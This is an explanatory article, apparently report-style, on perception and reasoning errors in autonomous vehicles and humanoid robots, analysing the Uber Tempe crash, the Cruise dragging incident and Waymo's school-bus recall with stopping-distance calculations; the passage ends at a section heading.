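# Perception and reasoning errors in self-driving cars and humanoid robots on public streets

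## How self-driving cars and humanoid robots see, predict and decide

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in traffic without a human driver. A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, usually with two legs, two arms and cameras in its head. When either machine acts on its own, learned software uses sensor data to estimate, many times a second, what is nearby, where it is, how it is moving and what it will probably do next. The machine then acts on that estimate. A wrong estimate is a perception error, while a poor choice based on a roughly correct estimate is a reasoning error.

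Self-driving cars have a much longer public record than humanoid robots. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, has driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). No humanoid maker has comparable experience on public streets.

### Levels of automation

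"Self-driving" is a loose term, and SAE International, the engineering body that most of the industry follows, discourages it. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). Most public debate is about Levels 2 and 4.

At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and supervises. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) works this way. At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task and handles its own failures, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. The levels describe the roles that the design assigns to the human and the software, regardless of how well they perform them, so someone who reads messages in a Level 2 car is still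 its driver. The human driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes at Level 2, while at Level 4 only other software can stop a mistake from affecting how the car drives.

A Level 4 system is also limited to its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Some of these conditions can change during a trip, as when rain sets in or lane markings disappear, and under J3016 the ADS determines when the change is serious enough to stop normal driving. Recognising the edge of the domain is therefore also a perception task that the software can get wrong.

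### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph past a delivery van at the kerb, and a person walks out from behind the van.

The sensors have to detect the person. Waymo's cars use cameras to capture the colour of traffic lights and the words on signs, lidar to measure distance with laser pulses, and radar to measure speed, even in heavy rain, fog or dust. Tesla relies on cameras. None of these sensors helps much while the van hides the person completely, and low sun or a dirty lens can delay detection further once the person comes into view.

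In the next step, detection, a neural network turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence score. A person stepping out from behind a van may get a low score because only a shoulder and a leg are visible. Engineers choose a threshold below which the software discards a possible object. Raising it makes the car less likely to brake for steam and shadows but more likely to miss people who are partly hidden. The software can also get the type wrong. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian mistaken for a stationary object, which can lead to a completely unsuitable manoeuvre.

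Tracking software then links successive detections of an object into a track, a running record of its position, speed and type. A single snapshot shows little about how a person is moving, so the first estimate of her speed is poor and improves over the next fraction of a second. In a crowd, the software may also attach a new detection to the wrong person's track and calculate a movement that didn't happen.

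The system uses the tracks to predict what happens next. Waymo describes its software as predicting many possible paths for each road user, with different expectations for a car, a cyclist and a pedestrian. The person by the van might stop at its edge and look, or she might keep walking, and the car's behaviour depends on how much weight the system gives each possibility. It also depends on whether the predictions take the car's own plan into account. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system drives assertively if it assumes other people will respond to the car's plan, and more reactively if it leaves the plan out of its predictions. An assertive system may in effect assume that the pedestrian will wait.

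The planner, the part of the software that chooses the next movements, compares candidate paths on collision risk, traffic law, progress and comfort. In this scene, it can best prevent a collision by slowing down beside the van before anyone is visible, because the van may hide someone. Finally, the control software converts the chosen path into steering and brake commands, but a wet road or a slow brake can leave the car away from its planned position.

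### Stopping distance

Time lost at any of these stages turns into distance. If a car moves at speed v, brakes after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. The first term is the ground it covers before the brakes act. The second follows from the even fall in speed: the car takes v/a seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way. At 40 mph, which is 17.9 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and hard braking at 7 m/s², the terms come to about 9 m and 23 m, or 32 m in all.

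At 40 mph, each second of delay in recognising a pedestrian adds 18 m to the stopping distance. If she is 32 m ahead, a car that recognises her at once stops just short of her, but a car that takes one second longer has only about 5 m left to brake and hits her at roughly 35 mph. Approach speed matters just as much. At 20 mph, a car that recognised her at once would need about 10 m to stop.

A crash much like this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, and it brought in the two federal bodies that examine most serious cases in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their probable cause and issues recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

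According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old got out of the last of five cars queueing near her school and crossed quickly between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a defect investigation within days. NHTSA wrote in its opening summary that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, using video, places the Suburban in the queue.

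Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports an impact speed below 6 mph and estimates, using the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. By the formula, if both brake at 7 m/s², that difference corresponds to the car starting to brake about 0.3 s sooner, which is believable because a computer doesn't need time to move a foot to the brake pedal. But the comparison appears to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. The 14 mph figure doesn't address whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, which is a question about planning.

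### Separate modules and end-to-end training

For years developers built each stage as a separate module and trained or programmed it on its own. This makes the system easy to inspect, because after a crash an engineer can open the object list and check whether it contained a pedestrian. But errors pass from one stage to the next, and later stages amplify them, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. If the detector labels a person as a post, the prediction module will predict that the object will stay where it is. Training a detector alone also gives the same weight to detecting a parked car 80 m away as to detecting the pedestrian in front of the bumper.

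End-to-end training deals with this by judging the whole network on the path it produces from sensor data. The training procedure compares that path with a good one and uses the difference to adjust every layer, so the early layers come to represent whatever helps the driving. Tesla and the British company Wayve have both moved to this approach. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the old modules were much easier to debug but that writing human values into code proved very difficult, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering may not contain a list of objects, so engineers have much less to examine when they want to know why it failed to brake.

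Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' behavior and generate the car's path. Waymo trains all of it end to end but keeps readable outputs between the parts. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check guards against reckless paths but is probably less effective when the system misses a pedestrian, because by Waymo's description the readable objects it relies on come from the same model that proposes the path.

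It is hard to judge how deeply the companies disagree. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, maintains in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours also suit a company with its head start. Understanding AI considers the contrast overrated and cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who says "end-to-end" refers to a way of training that a system with several modules can also use. That seems right, so it is hard to predict from the label alone how a given car will fail. It is more useful to know which intermediate outputs exist and whether anything independent checks them.

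### Kinds of error

Five kinds of error recur in accounts of failures on the street.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The software confidently reports something that the sensor data do not support | The car brakes hard for a pedestrian on an empty crossing |
| Missed detection | The software fails to register a real object or condition | The person beside the van is absent from the object list until she is in the lane |
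| Misclassification | The software registers the object but assigns it the wrong type | A person standing still beside the van gets the label "post" |
| Wrong prediction | Object and type are right, the expected movement is wrong | The software expects her to stop at the van's edge, and she keeps walking |
| Reasoning error | The picture is largely right, the choice is wrong | The system registers both a green light and a police officer's raised hand, and the car follows the light |

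Four of the five can look the same to a bystander, who sees only that a car failed to brake when it should have. Telling them apart requires the vehicle's logs, which often only the company has.

Reasoning errors can occur even when the software has detected everything in the scene. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads on which the perception software finds a similar stretch of free space. One is a motorway with a traffic jam in the next lane, where the car may use the space. The other runs between a school and a waiting school bus just as lessons end. There, the legal speed may be too fast because children could cross between the parked cars. The date also matters, since children are less likely to be there on a holiday. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that work with images and text, similarly separates logical errors, which can occur when perception is correct, from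 overlooked cues, such as brake lights and gestures, and from hallucinated objects.

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus. AI researchers adopted the word for generative models, especially language models, which build text from likely next words and can therefore produce a fluent reference to a book that does not exist. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to cars by analogy. In its example, an insect was on the lens of a rear camera, and the software that stitches together a 360-degree view turned it into a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings.

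The word works well for phantom objects like this. Nascimento and colleagues apply it more broadly, to six kinds of distortion that include missed vehicles, blind regions and delayed data, which it describes poorly. A system that leaves a pedestrian off its object list has omitted something rather than invented it, and delayed data may be accurate about an earlier moment.

It is useful to distinguish between types of perception error because some raise the odds of a collision much more than others. In one study's 18,356 simulated runs, a car had to find a gap and cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. Without injected errors, it crashed in roughly one run in a hundred. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 and blind regions by 4.9, more than twice the increase from phantom vehicles (2.2) or delays of about 0.3 or 0.6 s (1.8). The exact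 figures apply to one junction and a deliberately simple controller, and the simulation had no pedestrians.

Phantoms and missed objects also cause harm in different ways. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a phantom by how much speed the car loses in responding to it, and a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error. A raw count of errors is therefore a poor guide to danger. Kaul and colleagues offer the scores as a way to find failures worth studying and do not treat them as proof of safety.

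Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again or look it up. But a car on the road has no refresh button, Thirumalai told Axios, and the best AI models "still hallucinate."

### Remote assistance and the minimal risk condition

One option for a Level 4 vehicle that cannot interpret a scene is remote assistance, in which a distant human supplies information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In an example from J3016, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. SAE International does not count remote driving, in which the distant human steers and brakes, as automation. The organisation also avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

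Human assistants can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

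A self-driving car can also enter a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this state without human help. Depending on the failure, the car may pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, or simply stop in its lane. Some risk remains if it stops in a live lane, where it is an obstacle and may block an ambulance.

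A self-driving car or humanoid robot can stop or send a question to a human only if its software detects a problem. An unfamiliar object with a low confidence score can trigger either response. But if the software never adds a pedestrian to its object list, it triggers neither, because it estimates that the road is clear.

### How humanoid robots differ

A humanoid that moves on its own goes through much the same stages, from sensors to a chosen movement, and all five kinds of error can occur in it, but its body changes their consequences. A car with its brakes on stays where it is, while a two-legged robot has to make constant small corrections at its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. Its arms and legs also swing through space that people expect to share. A car's planner is meant to keep the whole vehicle away from pedestrians, whereas a humanoid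 has to come within reach of people to hand over a parcel or shake hands.

The larger difference in studying failures is that a humanoid in public often makes few decisions itself. Remote operators control many of them, and others run a fixed routine such as a dance, repeating recorded movements with little or no adjustment for people who step closer. If such a robot hits a spectator, the cause may be an operator's slip, a loose joint or the lack of a barrier. None of these is an error of autonomous judgement, just as a crash under remote driving would not count as an error by an ADS. J3016 covers only motor vehicles. The public usually learns of a humanoid's failure from a bystander's video, which shows the blow or the fall but seldom shows what was controlling the robot.

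## Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing its estimate of what lay ahead until it was too late to stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misinterpreted the collision, which made a normally safe manoeuvre dangerous.

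### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the first crash and draws on the car's logs. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar, cameras and an automated driving system (ADS) that was still in development. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was heading north at about 44 mph, just under the limit. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median, where there was no crosswalk. It was dark, but the street lights were on and nothing blocked the view.

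The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked an object at her position until the car hit her. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it kept changing the label it gave her. The distances in the table are estimates that assume she walked at a steady pace from where the radar first detected her to the middle of the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from median kerb | Label | Past positions used? | Predicted path |
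|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 10 ft | Vehicle | None yet | None |
| 5.2 | 12 ft | Unknown object | No | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 18 ft | Vehicle | No | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 19 ft | Vehicle | Yes | North along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20 to 26 ft | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Lost at each change | Alternates between stationary and north |
| 2.6 | 26 ft | Bicycle | No | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 27 ft | Bicycle | Yes | North along the next lane |
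| 1.5 | 32 ft | Unknown object | No | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 34 ft | Bicycle | No | In the car's path |

On these figures, Herzberg walked at about 5.4 feet per second, and a tracker that kept her positions could have calculated that early from the distance she moved and the time taken. Between 5.6 and 4.2 seconds before impact, she moved about 8 feet sideways in 1.4 seconds. If she kept walking at that speed for another 4.2 seconds, she would be about 40 feet from the kerb, in the middle of the car's lane, when the car arrived.

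Whenever Uber's software changed an object's label, it treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software lost its estimate of the pedestrian's sideways speed and in most cases predicted that she would stay where she was.

Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the prediction was wrong because the software gave each type of object a likely goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane, so the software repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would head north, parallel to the car. A pedestrian label would have helped only if it had been stable, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from the observed speed of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian.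 Yet Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block.

The car had plenty of room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still about 243 feet from the point where it hit her. It needed about 127 feet to stop, according to the formula given earlier, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s².

### Why the car did not brake

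The software placed Herzberg in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact and registered an emergency, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During that second the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path while the operator took over, but no alert told the operator that the second had begun.

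Uber had designed the software to brake at its maximum after the delay only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, was probably a worse choice than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber limited jerk to 5 m/s³, and a rough calculation suggests that under that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more, even if it had started to brake at once.

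The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the pedestrian function worked. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

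With that system off, only the operator could have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

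The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor, and the evidence for this is strong. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy. People are also poor at this kind of supervision. The less often an automated system fails, the less likely the person monitoring it is to notice when it does, which researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

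### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then its software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for the possibility that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber had removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. Engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

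Uber also ran the crash through its new software in simulation. The software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is some evidence that the changes fixed the faults in this crash, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle situations Uber's engineers had not already studied.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By then Uber had stopped developing self-driving cars, after agreeing in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

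### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

Most of the public evidence about the second crash comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school points out that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is "known for working with defendants" (Stanford CIS, 2024). The unredacted timings are still detailed enough to check some of Exponent's conclusions.

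At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, with nobody on board, pulled away from a green light alongside a human-driven Nissan. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver later fled.

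The robotaxi perceived the woman accurately until the Nissan hit her. Its software had labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her for 35 seconds. Nearly two seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own route, and neither conflicted with it. It did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, or whether one of them might then end up in the robotaxi's lane.

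Exponent and independent experts disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane 21.5 feet ahead. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Carnegie Mellon's Koopman (2024) uses the same figures to argue that the car had enough time to stop and responded slowly for a computer.

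The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in view of one of the robotaxi's cameras. The robotaxi was then travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 75 feet from where it would hit her. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needed less than 30 feet to stop. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's claim that reacting to the first collision might not have helped. Exponent has the better case if the software could react only once she had landed in the lane, because braking at 0.78 seconds would have left no time to detect her.

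Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for speeding up earlier, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was walking across its lane. It sped up because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but Koopman argues that California law requires a driver to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. The rule he quotes is slightly looser, since it also lets a driver take other action to protect the pedestrian.

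### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the robotaxi's software began to lose track of her. It eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, but it was not reliably tracking a pedestrian there. Just before the robotaxi hit her, she was lying so close to the front bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane.

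The collision-detection software correctly registered that the car had hit something. It used the most recent tracking data to determine which side of the car had made contact, and because that data wrongly placed the woman beside the car, it recorded a side impact.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. After a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane and reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Pulling over may be sensible after a glancing blow to someone standing beside the car, but it is one of the worst things a car can do with a person underneath. The car pulled over because the software misjudged her position. The changing label made no difference, unlike in Tempe, because the software treated anything it had hit that was not a vehicle as a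 possible pedestrian.

A second error made the car move again after it had stopped in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register the spot as a place to stop. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the car pulled forward and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

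The car stopped after about 20 feet because her body was resisting its movement. This made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software responded as it would to a vehicle fault. Quinn Emanuel found that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, too late to help because the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should not move again without a human's approval. That would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor bump, but this seems a small problem compared with the risk of driving over someone. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

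Uber's change to its tracking would not have been enough to prevent Cruise's car from dragging the pedestrian. Uber's system repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg before the impact, and keeping her past positions would have made it easier to predict where she was going. After the impact, Cruise's system acted on a wrong assessment of the collision. It also needed to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian who disappears from the sensors during a collision is under the car.

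### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, the day after the crash. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions, without pointing it out themselves. But notes from a preparatory meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

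During the call with NHTSA, the presenter's internet connection kept failing, so the regulators did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent them the full video less than three hours later. City police, fire and transport officials saw it without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had more likely played the full video, perhaps with interruptions, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, so its view of the DMV meeting depends heavily on one side's memory.

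NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes and calls for a description of what happened before and after each one. Cruise's first written report, filed within a day, left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging at the time, but lawyers who did know reviewed his draft. In its ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. Cruise acknowledged that the car had pulled the woman forward only in its 30-day report, filed in November after General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

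Cruise was even less open with journalists. It told them the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying this for hours after its senior staff knew it was wrong. Executives were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The programmer Dan Luu, who summarised its report, considers Cruise's conduct normal for a large technology company, and probably more transparent than most. He thinks the scandal came from a clash between the culture of large technology companies and that of safety-critical engineering.

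In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence an NHTSA investigation. It was charged with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient finding.

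### Penalties and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise's heaviest penalty came first, when the California DMV suspended its permit to operate driverless cars in the state on 24 October 2023. The company soon paused its driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled its cars to update the software that chooses how to respond after a collision. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

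The fines were small by comparison. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*. The criminal case added $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions. The agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024), and its terms include further cooperation and annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. In a separate case before California's Public Utilities Commission, Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024).

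In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and move the technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

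## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. No known case ended in a collision. In Tempe and San Francisco, the software had failed to track a person accurately, whereas the cars whose behaviour led to Waymo's December 2025 recall at first correctly stopped or slowed for the bus. They then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm, the folding stop sign on the driver's side, was still out.

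Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in all 50 US states. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, according to an NHTSA statement in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

### Atlanta, 22 September 2025

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the summary that opened the investigation, describes the Atlanta case that first drew federal attention. The car, with no safety operator inside, came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus, where children were getting off, and stopped. It then turned slightly right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus and drove down the road past the bus's entire left side. It passed close to the children, the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out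 from the front bumper to keep children where the bus driver can see them.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and had kept a safe distance from the children. If so, the first mistake was a missed detection. But the crossing arm and the children were on the car's side of the bus, and both are strong signs that a bus is unloading.

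NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

### Two rules in conflict

In December Waymo gave a different explanation, covering a group of incidents, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Waymo had designed its cars to stop for a school bus with active signals, but also to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could therefore classify itself as blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the road.

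The feature for priority vehicles was already in the software and had not caused this behaviour before. The trigger was a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September and which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo gave no further detail, but prediction matters here because the software would classify a car waiting beside a bus as an obstacle only if it predicted that the bus would pull out, rather than stay put while children board.

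| Software version | Does the car conclude that it is blocking a priority vehicle? | "Stay stopped for the school bus" | "Get out of a priority vehicle's way" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | Rarely or never | Applies | Does not apply | The car waits |
| August release | Sometimes, wrongly | Applies but loses | Applies and wins | The car drives on |
| After the November hotfix | Possibly still | Applies and wins | Applies but loses | The car waits |

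This was a wrong prediction followed by a reasoning error. The ranking of the two rules was probably always wrong, but it made no difference while the rules rarely applied at the same time. An update that breaks something that used to work is called a regression, and this kind is hard to catch because a new prediction model can be more accurate on average, and do well in tests that compare its predictions with what road users did, while mispredicting stationary school buses. To find the fault, engineers would have to run the whole system, including the planner, through encounters with school buses and check whether the car remains stopped.

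Waymo changed the ranking so that a car no longer puts clearing the way above waiting for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is more reliable than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should wait even when it wrongly concludes that it is in the way. The change may have a drawback in rare cases, such as when an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus. As Waymo describes the remedy, the car would stay where it is. The new ranking helps only if the software has recognised that the bus's signals are active.

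### From the first event to the recall

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and no citation followed. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident, because Waymo named no city and the Atlanta car came to a stop.

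In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in how often its cars passed school buses and identified the conflict between the two rules. An internal safety committee decided on 30 October to issue a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall didn't change how they drove, but it put the defect on the public record. Pressure from NHTSA may have contributed to the decision. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

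Waymo linked 12 citations to the conflict, all between 25 September and 14 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) alone, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Either at least seven of those violations had another cause or Waymo's count was incomplete.

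Other evidence also suggests that the August release explains only part of the problem. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so the cases there seem to have started months before the release. And if Waymo's engineers were looking into an increased rate, the cars must sometimes have passed stopped school buses before the increase.

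### Violations after the fix

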